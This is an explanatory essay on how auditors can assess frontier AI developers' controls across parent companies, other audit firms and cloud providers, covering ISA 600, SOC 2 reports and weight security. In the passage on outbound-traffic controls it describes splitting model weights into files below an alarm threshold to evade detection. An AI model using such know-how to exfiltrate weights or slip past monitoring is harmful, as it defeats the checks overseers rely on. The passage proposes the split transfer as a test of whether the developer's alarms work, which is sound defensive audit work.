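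An auditor who has accepted that a control is common across the group shouldn't accept, without good evidence, a parent's claim that a failure at another subsidiary has nothing to do with the developer. The auditor can't count good results from the sister companies in the developer's favour and disregard the bad ones. The IAASB guidance similarly states that errors found in one part of a group may indicate a systemic problem in a common control that affects other parts.

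### Cases that strain the idea of a common control

A newly acquired developer may spend months on its old systems. The IAASB guidance cites recent acquisitions as one reason a group may have IT systems it has not integrated. Until the developer moves to the parent's system, the parent's control doesn't protect it, even if the group's policy already formally applies. If the developer moves on July 1, an auditor examining the calendar year has one control to test for the first six months and another for the rest. The auditor also needs to examine the move itself, because staff may have copied old accounts into the new system without fresh approval or left the old login page working for weeks.

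Exemptions are easier to overlook because the systems match. A parent might excuse the developer from the approval rule so that its researchers can work faster. The control could still be common to the other three subsidiaries, but tests of it would no longer support a conclusion about the developer. The auditor would have to test whatever replaced it. An exemption for another subsidiary can also matter if its staff can access the developer's systems. The auditor should ask for a list of exemptions and compare it with the software's settings, since people sometimes grant exceptions without recording them.

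A parent's power to override the developer's release decisions creates a different difficulty. Suppose the developer's framework requires its safety team to approve every release, and the auditor finds an approval for each one. If the parent's chief executive can order a release anyway, those approvals may mean that nobody used that power, or that the safety team gave in before anyone had to use it.

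The useful evidence is the order of events: when the safety team received its test results, when the parent set a launch date, and whether the approval came before or after that date. Sampling releases won't settle this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that pace, one developer would release three or four a year, and the auditor could examine all of them.

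If nobody used the override during the year, the auditor can judge only the design of the safeguards around it, such as a rule that the chief executive must give written reasons to the developer's board. In the audit report that X (2025) published under the Digital Services Act, BDO, another accounting firm, took a similar approach to 14 obligations that had not come up during the period. It assessed the design of X's processes and controls but did not test how they operated.

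A non-profit parent might have a safety committee with the power to stop a release. If no model can be released without the committee's consent, the committee is a direct control over releases, and the auditor has to test it as one. Confirming that it exists and meets regularly, as an auditor might for an entity-level control, is not enough. The question of whether the control is common does not apply, because the committee makes a specific decision about one developer. For each release, the auditor would want to know what the members received, how long they had to read it, whether it matched the original test records, and whether the developer waited for their answer. A committee might approve every release whether or not it reviewed them carefully, so its questions and requests for further tests would be better evidence than its votes.

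Under the White House accord, the board committee that oversees a company's controls also receives the auditor's reports. If the committee is itself the control being tested, the auditor would be giving it findings about its own work. The parent's full board seems a better recipient for those findings.

### Using the parent's internal auditors

The parent may already employ internal auditors who test these controls. They normally report to the company's board so that they can examine its managers with some independence. A separate international standard, ISA 610, covers how far an outside auditor can use their work. According to the IAASB's summary in the group standard, the outside auditor must evaluate how far the internal auditors' position in the company and the company's policies support their objectivity, how competent they are, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined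 way, including quality control.

The parent's internal auditors may have tested, for example, 60 account closures during the year. The developer's auditor can consider relying on that work if the internal auditors report to the board rather than the head of IT, understand login systems, and kept records of what they sampled and why. The developer's auditor should then ask how many of the 60 accounts belonged to the developer, because an internal audit of the whole group, like a pooled sample, may include few or none of them. Ideally, the auditor should also repeat some of the tests. The internal auditors' view deserves less weight on questions such as whether the parent's chief executive pressured the safety team, because they would be judging the head of their own employer, and reporting to the board only partly solves that problem.

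An outside auditor can also direct a company's internal auditors in helping with the audit. EY's contract with Google allows EY to read relevant internal audit reports. If internal audit staff assist EY directly, the contract requires that they be free to follow EY's instructions without interference from others at the company. This clause is conditional, so it doesn't show that any of them did assist.

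AI companies may have little internal audit work for an auditor to use. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with developers' own safety frameworks. Most outside checks were either standard security certifications or assessments of particular model capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their management of systemic risk, but it does not specify who should do the work.

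One paper proposes that internal auditors test the parent company's controls at three levels. They would examine the model, including whether tests of dangerous capabilities are valid; the systems around it, including access controls and the protection of weights; and governance, including release gates and the power to override them. The team could be in-house, outsourced, or a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The paper favours the mixture for its flexibility, since the company can restrict the most sensitive information to a few people and still gain some outside credibility. Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI companies in 2024, expected it would be difficult to keep such a team independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

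The paper also estimates how quickly findings go out of date. Findings about a model age fastest, because attackers develop new methods and the model changes. Findings about access controls last longer, and those about governance last longest. The durability of governance findings would help an outside auditor who wants to use a parent's internal audit report for a whole year, but the report could miss later overrides. Someone can quickly break a company's rules on who may approve a release, even if the rules themselves stay the same for years. The proposal draws on professional standards and published research, so it does not yet show how well such a team would work at an AI company.

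### The Digital Services Act audits

The closest working precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. Several of the audited companies are Irish subsidiaries of American technology groups, so their auditors face much the same question as the auditor of an AI developer with a parent company.

In the 2025 report on Google's app store, the managers of Google Ireland Limited accept responsibility for the processes and controls. They say they asked Google LLC, the group's main American company, and its relevant subsidiaries to take certain action needed for compliance and to provide access, support and formal statements from their managers. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), Google Ireland's managers called themselves "solely responsible" for all processes and controls. The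 newer wording makes it clearer that other companies also have to act, but it doesn't prove that anything changed in practice.

EY's contract requires Google Ireland to provide access to the relevant systems, staff and premises, including those of relevant subcontractors. If EY's tests might disrupt another company's systems, Google Ireland must get any consent needed. If Google Ireland withholds information, it must tell EY immediately, and EY may treat the gap as a limit on the audit. An AI developer's auditor could ask for the same terms. EY's team worked from San Jose, and the firm also audits Alphabet, Google's ultimate parent. That probably makes the group's systems easier for EY to understand, but it also gives EY more business to lose if it displeases the group.

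The audit report is much less clear about how EY treated controls run by Google LLC. EY's opinion and its account of sampling do not discuss them separately. In describing its tests of the app store's contact points, EY refers to "management" and "the audited service" without identifying whose staff or systems it examined. EY gave no opinion on whether Google's internal controls were effective. For the Act's rules on compliance staff and transparency reports, it mostly chose not to rely on controls. In several of these cases a suitable control existed, but EY considered it more efficient to check the result directly.

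The other Irish companies' reports are no more helpful on this point. BDO's opinion on X and the company's own statement attribute the controls to the Irish subsidiary and mention none run by a parent. Apple's Irish subsidiary likewise describes evaluating the app store's systems and controls as its own responsibility (Apple, 2025). The EU's rules for these audits, available on EUR-Lex, may partly explain this, because they define control risk in terms of the audited company's internal controls and leave no obvious place for a parent's.

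A few reports don't show how every auditor handles the question. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines, and some of their auditors may have dealt with parent companies more explicitly. The audits also have a weakness that audits of AI developers may share. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* notes that platforms set some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. A developer in Illinois will similarly write the framework its auditor judges it against.

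An auditor of an AI developer could adopt the written request to the parent and the contract's access terms. EY's way of avoiding reliance on controls would be harder to adopt. EY checked that users could find the app store's contact page by opening it from an internet address in the EU, but an auditor has no such simple way to check whether model weights have been copied. The auditor would also need a stricter tolerance than EY's. A control that worked for 95% of the period, which EY accepted, could still let a departed engineer log in on 18 days a year.

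## Using the work of other auditors in a group

The developer's auditor may find that another firm already audits the parent. Large corporate groups often use several audit firms. The group auditor gives the opinion on the whole group's accounts, and component auditors examine particular subsidiaries or activities on its behalf. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this arrangement, and American regulators have inspected such audits for years, so there is some evidence of how often they go wrong.

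### How a group auditor directs another firm

Suppose a group auditor in New York wants a firm in Seoul to test controls at a Korean subsidiary. Under ISA 600, the group auditor asks the Seoul firm to confirm that it will cooperate and do the work requested. It also has to establish that the firm is independent and competent. If the firm has breached the independence rules and nobody has satisfactorily dealt with the breach, the group auditor can't use its work, however good it is. If the firm lacks some competence, such as knowledge of the industry, the group auditor can sometimes compensate by supervising it more closely or doing some of the testing itself.

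The group audit's independence rules apply to the Seoul firm and may differ from the ones it follows at home. For instance, Korean rules might let the firm advise the subsidiary on login software when the group audit's rules don't. To judge the firm's competence, the group auditor can read published inspection reports, ask colleagues who have worked with the firm, and discuss the risks with its staff.

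The group auditor then tells the Seoul firm what it expects and which risks matter. If the risks are high and the Seoul firm designs its own tests, the group auditor must evaluate whether those tests are suitable. American rules are more specific about the paperwork. The PCAOB explained in a Federal Register notice (2022) that the lead auditor, its term for the firm in charge, must obtain a written description of the planned tests and reply in writing with any changes it needs. During the work, the group auditor can hold calls, read the other firm's working papers, and attend its closing meeting with the subsidiary's managers. If the two firms have never worked together, more detailed instructions and more frequent calls may be sensible.

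When the work is done, ISA 600 requires the component auditor to report its conclusion and other matters, including whether it did what the group auditor asked, any control weaknesses it found, signs of management bias, and certain frauds. In an audit of controls over model weights, reporting only that the controls were effective would be inadequate. If three of 40 technician visits had no work order, for example, the group auditor would want to know this and how the technicians explained it. The group auditor could then decide whether to read more of the working papers or order further tests.

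This review gives the audit a second chance to find a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the component auditor misses 20% of problems and the review finds half of those. Both firms would then miss 10% of problems, compared with 20% if the group auditor filed the report without reviewing it. In either case, the partner who leads the group audit remains accountable for the whole opinion.

### When the developer is the subsidiary

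These rules put the parent's auditor in charge. However, an AI developer's auditor often audits the subsidiary and needs information from the parent's auditor, which ISA 600 gives it no power to instruct.

The standard provides one route for information to pass from the group auditor down to a subsidiary. It applies when a component auditor also gives its own opinion on the subsidiary's accounts. If the group auditor learns of something that may be significant to those accounts, and the subsidiary's managers may not know about it, the group auditor must ask the parent's managers to tell them. If the parent's managers refuse, the group auditor must raise the matter with the parent's board or equivalent body. If that fails, it must consider advising the component auditor to hold back its report, as far as confidentiality allows.

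A similar duty would be useful at an AI group. The parent's auditor might discover that an administrator had reset several of the developer's accounts without approval. That could be irrelevant to anyone's financial statements, so the existing duty might not apply. The developer's auditor would have to negotiate an equivalent duty with the parent and its auditor before starting work.

Alternatively, the developer's auditor can hire and direct another firm to test the parent's help desk, though the parent would still have to give that firm access. The IAASB notes that ISA 600 may be useful outside group audits when an audit team includes people from another firm, for example to test a distant shared service centre.

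### What a reader can conclude from the report

Like the British standard on service providers, ISA 600 prohibits the audit report from mentioning other auditors unless the law requires it. If the report does mention them, it must make clear that this doesn't reduce the group auditor's responsibility. A reader can tell that one firm is responsible for the whole opinion, but not whether that firm did nearly all the work or barely half.

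American rules usually have the same result, since a lead auditor that uses another firm's work normally has to supervise that work and take responsibility for it. The exception is a divided report under AS 1206, in which the lead auditor names the other firm but doesn't supervise it. Readers of a divided report should therefore hold each firm responsible for its own part and read both reports. They can do so because the named firm's report must be filed with the SEC. If that report contains a reservation, the PCAOB requires the lead auditor to mention it unless the matter is clearly trivial for the company's accounts.

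The PCAOB's *AS 1205*, the predecessor of the current standard, stated that a reference to another firm in the lead auditor's report indicates divided responsibility and does not qualify the opinion, so reading it as a warning would be a mistake. Lead auditors disclosed only 36 to 42 divided audits a year from 2018 to 2021. The PCAOB gives a company acquired late in the year as an example of when responsibility might be divided.

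Even then, the lead auditor has to make sure that someone tests how the two sets of accounts fit together, including transactions between the companies. A divided audit of an AI group would need the same check. One firm could confirm that the developer sent a daily list of departing engineers, and another that the parent closed every account on the lists it received. If the parent's mail filter had blocked the lists for two weeks, both findings could be correct while former engineers still had access. To catch this, someone has to compare the lists sent with the lists received.

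### Component performance materiality

Financial auditors look only for errors large enough to matter to readers of the accounts, and the cut-off is called materiality. But in a group, errors that are too small to matter at each subsidiary may matter when added together.

Suppose a group has five subsidiaries, and an error of €10 million would matter in its accounts. The group auditor plans its work around a lower figure, say €7 million, to leave a margin. If each component auditor also looked only for errors above €7 million, each could miss one of €6 million, and the group's accounts could be wrong by €30 million. The group auditor therefore gives each component auditor a smaller figure, called component performance materiality. If that figure is €2 million, five missed errors just below it would total slightly less than €10 million.

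The IAASB requires the component figure to be lower than the group's planning figure, which is €7 million here. The calculation above sets the component figure cautiously, since some errors would overstate profits and others would understate them, partly cancelling out. Component auditors must also report any errors they find above a much lower threshold, perhaps €200,000, so that the group auditor can add them up.

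### Why the size of a unit is a poor guide for model weights

The method works for financial audits because an error at a subsidiary with 1% of the group's assets will usually be small for the group. But a testing team with 1% of the group's computers may hold a complete copy of the model weights. An auditor who allowed weaker controls there because the team was small would be wrongly assuming that a small unit can cause only a small loss.

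Under ISA 600, a recent acquisition or a major change can be a reason to examine even a small unit. The objection is therefore to setting the tolerance by size, and an auditor of an AI developer can still use the standard's approach to choosing where to work.

The concern about accumulation also applies to probabilities, not just euros. Suppose ten sites each hold a complete copy of the weights, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance at each site that someone stole them and the audit missed it. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one missed theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To limit the overall chance to 5% or less, the auditor could allow 0.5% at each site. The overall chance can't exceed the sum of the chances at the ten sites, whether or not the sites are independent.

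An auditor probably couldn't measure a risk of 0.5% confidently. But the calculation shows that every additional copy makes the audit harder, and that a small site needs as strict a limit as a large one. Deleting six unnecessary copies might strengthen the auditor's conclusion more than a lot of extra testing would.

Component materiality carries over almost unchanged to some safety questions, such as those about computing operations, which add up as euros do. An auditor might want to know, for instance, whether a company had trained an undeclared model above the Illinois Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the auditor tolerated 3 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations at each of four clusters, the total could reach 1.2 × 10²⁶, enough for such a model. A limit of 2 × 10²⁵ per cluster would keep the total to at most 8 × 10²⁵.

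### How often other auditors' work is deficient

Lead auditors of companies listed in the United States have to disclose on Form AP which other firms took part in the audit. The PCAOB analyzed the 2021 filings and reported in the Federal Register notice that 26% of all audits, and 68% of audits of Fortune 500 companies, used other firms. One audit involved 63 other firms. In 19% of the audits that used other firms, those firms did more than 30% of the total hours.

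The PCAOB also inspects some of the work that one firm does for another. Between 2011 and 2019, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 25% to 45% of the work they selected. The rate peaked at around 40% in 2012 and 2013 and then settled near 30%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk, so the rate for all such work may well be lower.

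Auditors working alone may do no better than 30%. The PCAOB's *Spotlight Staff Preview 2022 Inspection Observations* reports serious deficiencies in 29% of all inspected audits in 2020 and 34% in 2021, with about 40% expected for 2022. The comparison is rough because the years don't overlap with the other series, and a whole audit presumably offers more places to find a fault than one firm's part of it. The figures show that a competent-looking report from a licensed firm is often weaker than it appears, but not that using another firm makes an audit worse.

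In some audits, other auditors ignored the lead auditor's instructions or didn't tell it about significant problems, and in one enforcement case they misrepresented the work they had done. Lead auditors also made mistakes. In some audits, the partner in charge couldn't speak, read or write the language of the foreign staff doing the work. Some deficiencies went unnoticed even though the lead auditor had followed the rules then in force.

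Supervision seems to help. In 2019, inspectors saw better work where the firms communicated regularly, and the PCAOB thinks closer supervision by some large firms may have contributed to the decline after 2013. That explanation is plausible, but there is no comparison group to rule out other causes. Belonging to the same international network isn't a substitute for supervision. The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* reports continuing shortcomings in planning, supervision and evaluation, including where the firms were members of one network.

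The PCAOB knew of relatively few studies linking the use of other auditors to audit quality. *Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits* (Carson, Simnett, Thürheimer and Vanstraelen, 2022), which it quotes, found that component auditors improve quality as long as the principal auditor does a substantial amount of the work, but that quality falls when their involvement exceeds a certain level. The quoted finding doesn't include that level or the size of the effect, so auditors can't use it to decide how much work to delegate.

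The PCAOB explains that supervision is weak because it costs the lead auditor money and investors can't see how much of it took place. Readers of an AI audit won't be able to see this either, and they will also lack inspection figures. There is little reason to expect a new profession without agreed standards to fail less often than financial auditors.

### Parmalat and the account that didn't exist

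The international rules on group audits grew out of several large frauds in multinational groups with more than one audit firm. The PCAOB's notice cites the example of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in December 2003. Its accounts included nearly €4 billion in cash and securities that a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, supposedly held at Bank of America. The bank announced that no such account existed.

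Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Bonlat, and Deloitte's Italian firm was the group's main auditor. The audit evidence included a letter confirming the balance, which had been forged in the bank's name.

A simple check would have exposed the fraud. The auditor finds the bank's address independently, sends the request there without involving the company, and has the bank reply directly. Bank of America would have answered that it had no account for Bonlat. If the company forwards the request or supplies the address, it can forge the reply.

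With so much money in one account, the main auditor could also have made this check, either by writing to the bank itself or by asking how Bonlat's auditor had sent its request. A summary recording that the bank had confirmed the balance would have looked the same whether the letter was real or forged. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, and neither would component materiality, since €4 billion was far above any sensible threshold.

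An auditor checking where model weights are stored can make the same mistake with a contractor's statement that it has deleted its copy. If the developer forwarded the statement, the auditor should write to the contractor directly to confirm it.

### Who answers for a specialist's error

Few firms understand both corporate controls and frontier models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors use subcontractors or form consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. An assurance firm might lead the audit while one specialist tests the model for dangerous capabilities and another examines data-centre security.

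Suppose the data-centre specialist tests the wrong cluster and finds no problems, and the lead auditor publishes a favourable conclusion. Under the proposal, the lead auditor is responsible to readers for the mistake. It may recover money from the specialist under their contract, but that does not help a reader who relied on the report.

The practical meaning of "responsible" is less clear. The PCAOB oversees lead auditors and the other firms that work with them, and it can punish both. The Illinois Act penalizes the developer for audit failures. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. Until something like this exists, a careless lead auditor mainly risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

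Reviewing another auditor's work is also harder in AI audits than in financial audits. A financial group auditor can usually judge a component auditor's work because both are accountants. An assurance firm hires a specialist in model evaluation because it can't do the work itself, so its review is likely to be weakest where it relies on the specialist most. Closer supervision, the usual remedy, won't help much if the supervisor doesn't understand the test.

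Even without special knowledge, the lead auditor can still compare the serial numbers of the machines tested with the developer's list of machines that hold the weights. That check would have shown that the wrong cluster was tested. For the technical judgements, it can pay a second specialist to repeat part of the work without seeing the first one's results. It should also ask each specialist for a written account of its dealings with the developer, because an evaluator that hopes to win the developer's next testing contract has a reason to be lenient. American lead auditors must request such an account from other audit firms.

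A consortium needs even more care, because it may have no lead at all. If each member answers only for its own chapter, the audit is divided and nobody has agreed to check how the chapters fit together. One member should sign for the whole and do enough of the work to justify signing. PCAOB inspectors have found firms that signed audit reports after doing little or none of the auditing. For divided audits, the PCAOB now ordinarily considers a firm unfit to lead if the other firms it names audit more than half of the company's assets or revenues. Hours or assets would be a crude measure for an AI audit, so a better test might be whether the lead auditor could explain, without calling the specialist, why the evidence supports each main conclusion.

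Readers of an AI audit report should know which subcontracted specialists worked on the audit. Under ISA 600, the audit report does not mention component auditors. In the United States, however, the lead auditor names the larger participants on Form AP even when it takes responsibility for the whole audit, so disclosure needn't weaken responsibility. An AI audit report could similarly list each subcontractor, the systems it tested and its share of the hours.

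## Using an assurance report from a compute provider

A compute provider that won't let a customer's auditor inspect its data centers will usually send a report by its own auditor instead, along with a letter that brings the report up to date and perhaps a certificate or two. Financial auditors have well-established rules for reading such documents, but applying those rules to model weights is new, and the documents weren't written with weights in mind.

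### What the documents cover

The most common reports belong to the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed. Certificates and government authorisations often accompany these reports.

| Document | Subject | Main readers | Evidence that controls worked over a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | Controls at a provider that could affect its customers' accounts | Customers and their financial auditors | Yes, if it is a type 2 report |
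| ISAE 3402 report | The international counterpart of SOC 1 | The same | Yes, if it is a type 2 report |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Customers and others who understand the service | Yes, if it is a type 2 report |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing information security | Anyone | Little, because the certificate contains no test results |
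| FedRAMP authorisation | The security of a particular cloud service for use by the US government | Federal agencies | Some, though other customers may not see the underlying tests |

A SOC 2 report is normally the most useful of these for an audit of weight security. A SOC 1 report might concentrate on the system that calculates customers' bills, which affects their accounts but not the security of the weights. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a certification body found a working process for identifying and handling security risks within a stated scope. It doesn't show how many technician visits anyone checked or how many lacked a work order. A FedRAMP authorisation applies to a defined service, and cloud companies often run separate regions for government customers, so it may not cover a developer's cluster in a commercial region.

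### Type 1 and type 2 reports

Type 1 and type 2 reports both contain a description of the provider's system, written by the provider's managers, and an opinion by the provider's auditor. In a type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, and lists the tests and their results.

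The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, uses longer names for the two types but makes the same distinction. A report on design can help an auditor plan the work, but it gives no basis for assuming that the controls reduced the risk. Control risk in the audit risk model therefore stays at its maximum, and the auditor has to search for unauthorised copies of the weights as thoroughly as they would without the report.

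The provider decides which type to commission, although the PCAOB advises it to discuss the choice with its customers where possible. According to the Financial Reporting Council, the customer's contract generally determines whether the customer's auditor can get a report. The contract may also determine whether that auditor can speak to the provider's auditor. A developer that wants a clean audit in 2028 should therefore ask for a type 2 report, and for permission for its auditor to discuss the report with the provider's auditor, before it signs the lease on its chips.

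### Matching the report to a rented cluster

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps its unreleased weights on a cluster that a cloud company installed for it alone. The cluster fills one hall of a building that the cloud company leases from a property firm, whose guards control the doors. The developer's auditor is examining calendar year 2028. The cloud company sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering October 1, 2027 to September 30, 2028.

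The auditor begins with the managers' description of the system, because the report's opinion doesn't cover services outside it. The description lists 30 data centres, including the relevant one, and covers storage and virtual machines but not dedicated clusters. The auditor therefore asks the cloud company whether the same people and rules apply to dedicated clusters. It replies that the badge system is the same at every site, but that a separate team administers the machines in dedicated clusters. The report's tests of badges may therefore be relevant, but its tests of machine administrators are not, because they cover a different team.

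Both the British and American standards require a check of this kind, because the provider's auditor writes one report for many customers, and some of its tests may be irrelevant to what a particular customer's auditor needs to know. Even the badge tests may not have covered the developer's building. If the cloud company's auditor picked 25 visits at random and visits were spread evenly over the 30 sites, there is a 43% chance that none of the 25 was to that building. In that case, the result helps only if the badge system works the same way at every site, as with a parent company's common controls.

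The report's period overlaps with 2028 for nine months out of twelve, so it includes no tests from October to December 2028. If the 25 tests were spread evenly over the report's period, about 19 fell in 2028. With no failures in 19 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14.6% at 95% confidence, compared with 11.3% for all 25.

Providers usually cover such a gap with a bridge letter, in which their managers state that they know of no significant changes to the controls since the report ended. These letters commonly cover about three months. The provider's auditor normally has no part in them, so a bridge letter is a statement by management and not evidence that a control worked. It can still help the developer's auditor decide what to check. For example, if the managers mention that a new badge system started in November, the auditor knows to ask for records of visits in November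 and December.

The Financial Reporting Council lists factors that affect how much more evidence the auditor needs, including the length of the gap, the seriousness of the risk, and any changes in systems, procedures or staff. It also suggests extending the tests into the remaining months, or testing how the customer monitors the provider. A report on an earlier or later period can help when the overlap is small. If the cloud company's report had ended in December 2027, the auditor could not have relied on its tests as evidence about 2028 without further work.

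A type 2 report is also a poor guide to problems that the provider can already foresee. The PCAOB's *AI 18*, a set of interpretations of the American standard, gives the example of a provider that processes data correctly but has no proper disaster recovery plan. The provider's auditor need not report this weakness if it didn't affect processing during the period. The provider may disclose it in a separate section of the document, on which the auditor gives no opinion. Reassuring statements may also appear in that section, so readers should check which section they come from.

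### The provider's auditor and its tests

The auditor in the example has never heard of the firm that signed the cloud company's report. The Financial Reporting Council suggests asking the firm's professional body about the firm and checking whether a regulator oversees it. If the firm works under another country's standards, the auditor can get information about those standards from the body that sets them. In the United States, accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a selection of their work, and the auditor can ask for the latest result.

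Under the PCAOB standard, the provider's auditor should be independent of the provider but need not be independent of each customer. This is sensible when a provider has thousands of customers, but it leaves a gap in an AI audit because the provider's auditor might also earn large fees from the developer. The developer's auditor can close the gap by asking both companies about those fees.

The tests deserve more attention than the opinion. A typical entry might record that the cloud company's auditor checked whether a sample of technician visits had approved work orders, and end with "No relevant exceptions noted". An exception is a tested item for which the control did not work as described. Under the PCAOB interpretation, the provider's auditor must say whether it tested a sample or every item, but it need not disclose the total number of items. It has to give the sample size only if it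 found relevant exceptions.

A clean result can therefore come from a very small sample. If the sample contained only five visits, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 45%, four times the limit for 25 visits. The report could use the same wording for either sample, so the developer's auditor should ask how many visits were tested. These disclosure rules apply to reports that support financial audits, but asking for the sample size is just as useful with a SOC 2 report.

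If there are exceptions, the report must give the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions, and should include their cause if the provider's auditor identified it. This applies even if the provider's auditor concludes that the control achieved its purpose overall. Suppose the report shows that the badges of two of 40 former employees still worked for a week after they left. The opinion might still be favourable because guards also checked names against a list. The developer's auditor would want to know whether either badge opened the hall containing the weights, and whether anyone used that badge during the week.

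The Financial Reporting Council warns against rejecting a report just because it contains exceptions or a critical opinion. A report with a failed backup test may still contain good evidence about badge access. A report that describes two failures carefully can be more useful than one with a page of identical clean results, because it shows what the tester examined.

The developer's auditor usually has to send questions about the tests through the developer to the cloud company, which must agree before its own auditor can answer. If it agrees, the developer's auditor can visit the cloud company's auditor, read its test plans and review more of its working papers, as the PCAOB suggests. If it refuses, the developer's auditor has only the report and should give unexplained entries less weight.

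If the provider's auditor discovers fraud, the PCAOB's procedure requires it to find out whether the provider's managers have told the affected customers. If the managers refuse to tell them, the auditor takes the matter to the audit committee and, if the committee does not respond properly, considers resigning. The procedure doesn't include writing to the customers directly, so if a provider's auditor resigns partway through a year, the developer's auditor should ask why.

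### The customer's part

The provider's description of its system lists the controls that customers need to have in place for the provider's own controls to work. Auditors call these complementary user entity controls. In the example, the cloud company assumes that the developer will remove departing engineers' accounts, restrict who can use its encryption keys, and review its own access logs.

Such lists of customer controls are easy to skip, but an auditor who skips them may be unable to rely on any of the report. The developer's auditor should find who at the developer performs each relevant item and test whether they did so during the year. If nobody at the developer has heard of three of the twelve relevant items, for example, the cloud company's tests do not support the controls that depend on those three. Under the Financial Reporting Council standard, the matters an auditor may need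 to raise with the customer's managers and board include missing customer controls and controls that the provider seems to need but its report does not cover.

Sometimes the customer's own controls are enough without the provider's. The usual example in financial auditing is a company that outsources its payroll but recalculates a sample of the payments each month. Its auditor can test the recalculation and may not need to test the payroll firm. The nearest equivalent for model weights is an encrypted backup to which only the developer holds the key. A technician at the provider who copies the backup can't read it, so the auditor can concentrate on who at the developer could use the key.

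That approach doesn't work for a running model, because chips generally need the weights in readable form to compute with them. Whoever controls the machines may therefore be able to read the weights from memory. Some newer chips can keep memory encrypted and issue signed statements about their software, but these statements are a different kind of evidence from an auditor's report.

### Following a carved-out provider

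The property firm in the example is a subcontracted provider, a company that the cloud company depends on. The cloud company chooses one of two methods for dealing with it in the report. Under the inclusive method, the description and the tests cover the cloud company's own controls and the property firm's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, they leave out the property firm's controls.

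In our example, the report carves out the property firm, so the cloud company's auditor must state that its examination did not cover that firm. The cloud company's description must explain what the property firm does but, according to the PCAOB, ordinarily need not name it. A reader might learn only that "a third party provides physical security at leased sites". If a provider hides the existence of an important subcontractor, its auditor may have to qualify the opinion or state that the description is not fairly presented.

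The cloud company may carve out the property firm for practical reasons, not necessarily to avoid scrutiny. The property firm has not hired the cloud company's auditor and may refuse to give the auditor evidence or sign the formal statements the auditor needs. The PCAOB warns auditors to find out whether they can get both before agreeing to an inclusive report.

The developer's auditor has to continue from where the cloud company's auditor stopped. It asks for the property firm's name and assurance report, then checks the sites, dates, tests and customer controls again, this time with the cloud company as the customer. If the property firm assumes that the cloud company will send it an updated list of permitted visitors every day, the auditor needs evidence that the cloud company did, which it would miss by looking only at what the developer does.

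The property firm may in turn hire its guards from an agency. How far to follow the chain is a matter of judgement, based on what each company does and how significant that is. For weights, a sensible approach would be to follow it as long as the next company's staff could reach the machines, the keys or the network. The auditor could leave out a company that only maintains the grounds.

### Who controls what in the example

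The table lists the parts of the hypothetical cluster that a thief might attack. The third column describes what a typical SOC 2 report might contribute, though actual reports differ.

| Part | Who controls it | What the report would probably establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The property firm's guards control the doors; the cloud company approves visitors | The cloud company approved the visits in the sample | Whether the guards turned away people without approval |
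| Host administration | A separate cloud-company team maintains the developer's machines | Administrators of the listed services followed the access rules | Whether this team did, and whether it could read weights in memory |
| Encryption keys | The developer decides who can use them; the cloud company runs the service that stores them | The key service kept the cloud company's own staff away from customers' keys, if that service is on the list | Who at the developer used the keys, and where the readable weights went afterwards |
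| User access | The developer opens and closes its engineers' accounts | The login service enforced the settings that customers chose | Whether the developer chose safe settings and closed accounts on time |
| Outbound traffic | The developer sets the rules for what may leave; the cloud company runs the network | The cloud company controlled changes to its own network equipment | Whether the developer's rules would stop or detect a copy of the weights |

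The auditor can fill in much of the last column without entering the data centre, because the developer can supply its account records, key logs and traffic rules. Testing the traffic controls directly would be better than reviewing their settings. Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes and the developer's system raises an alarm for any transfer above 100 gigabytes. A thief could avoid the alarm by sending the weights as 21 files of about 95 gigabytes each. The auditor can ask the developer to send a meaningless file of the same total size, first whole and then in pieces, and see whether anyone notices.

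For evidence about the guards, the auditor needs the property firm's report or a visit. Host administration is the most serious gap, because the cloud company's report doesn't cover the team that could reach the weights most directly, and the developer can't see everything that team does. The auditor could ask for a separate test of the team's access during 2028. If the cloud company refuses, the auditor can't use a favourable report on 30 data centres to support a positive conclusion about the people who run this cluster.

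### What developers publish about partners' environments

A developer's published policies may include commitments about model weights on other companies' machines. Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, some models required the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic had to document how these models would meet the standard's criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. It also expected auditors to test a sample of the security controls for operating effectiveness.

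A promise to document safeguards is weaker than a promise to test them, because Anthropic could have kept it by comparing its own rules with a partner's written ones, without seeing any access records. Still, such a document would list the partner environments and the safeguards Anthropic believed each one had. An auditor could then look for each safeguard in the partner's assurance report.

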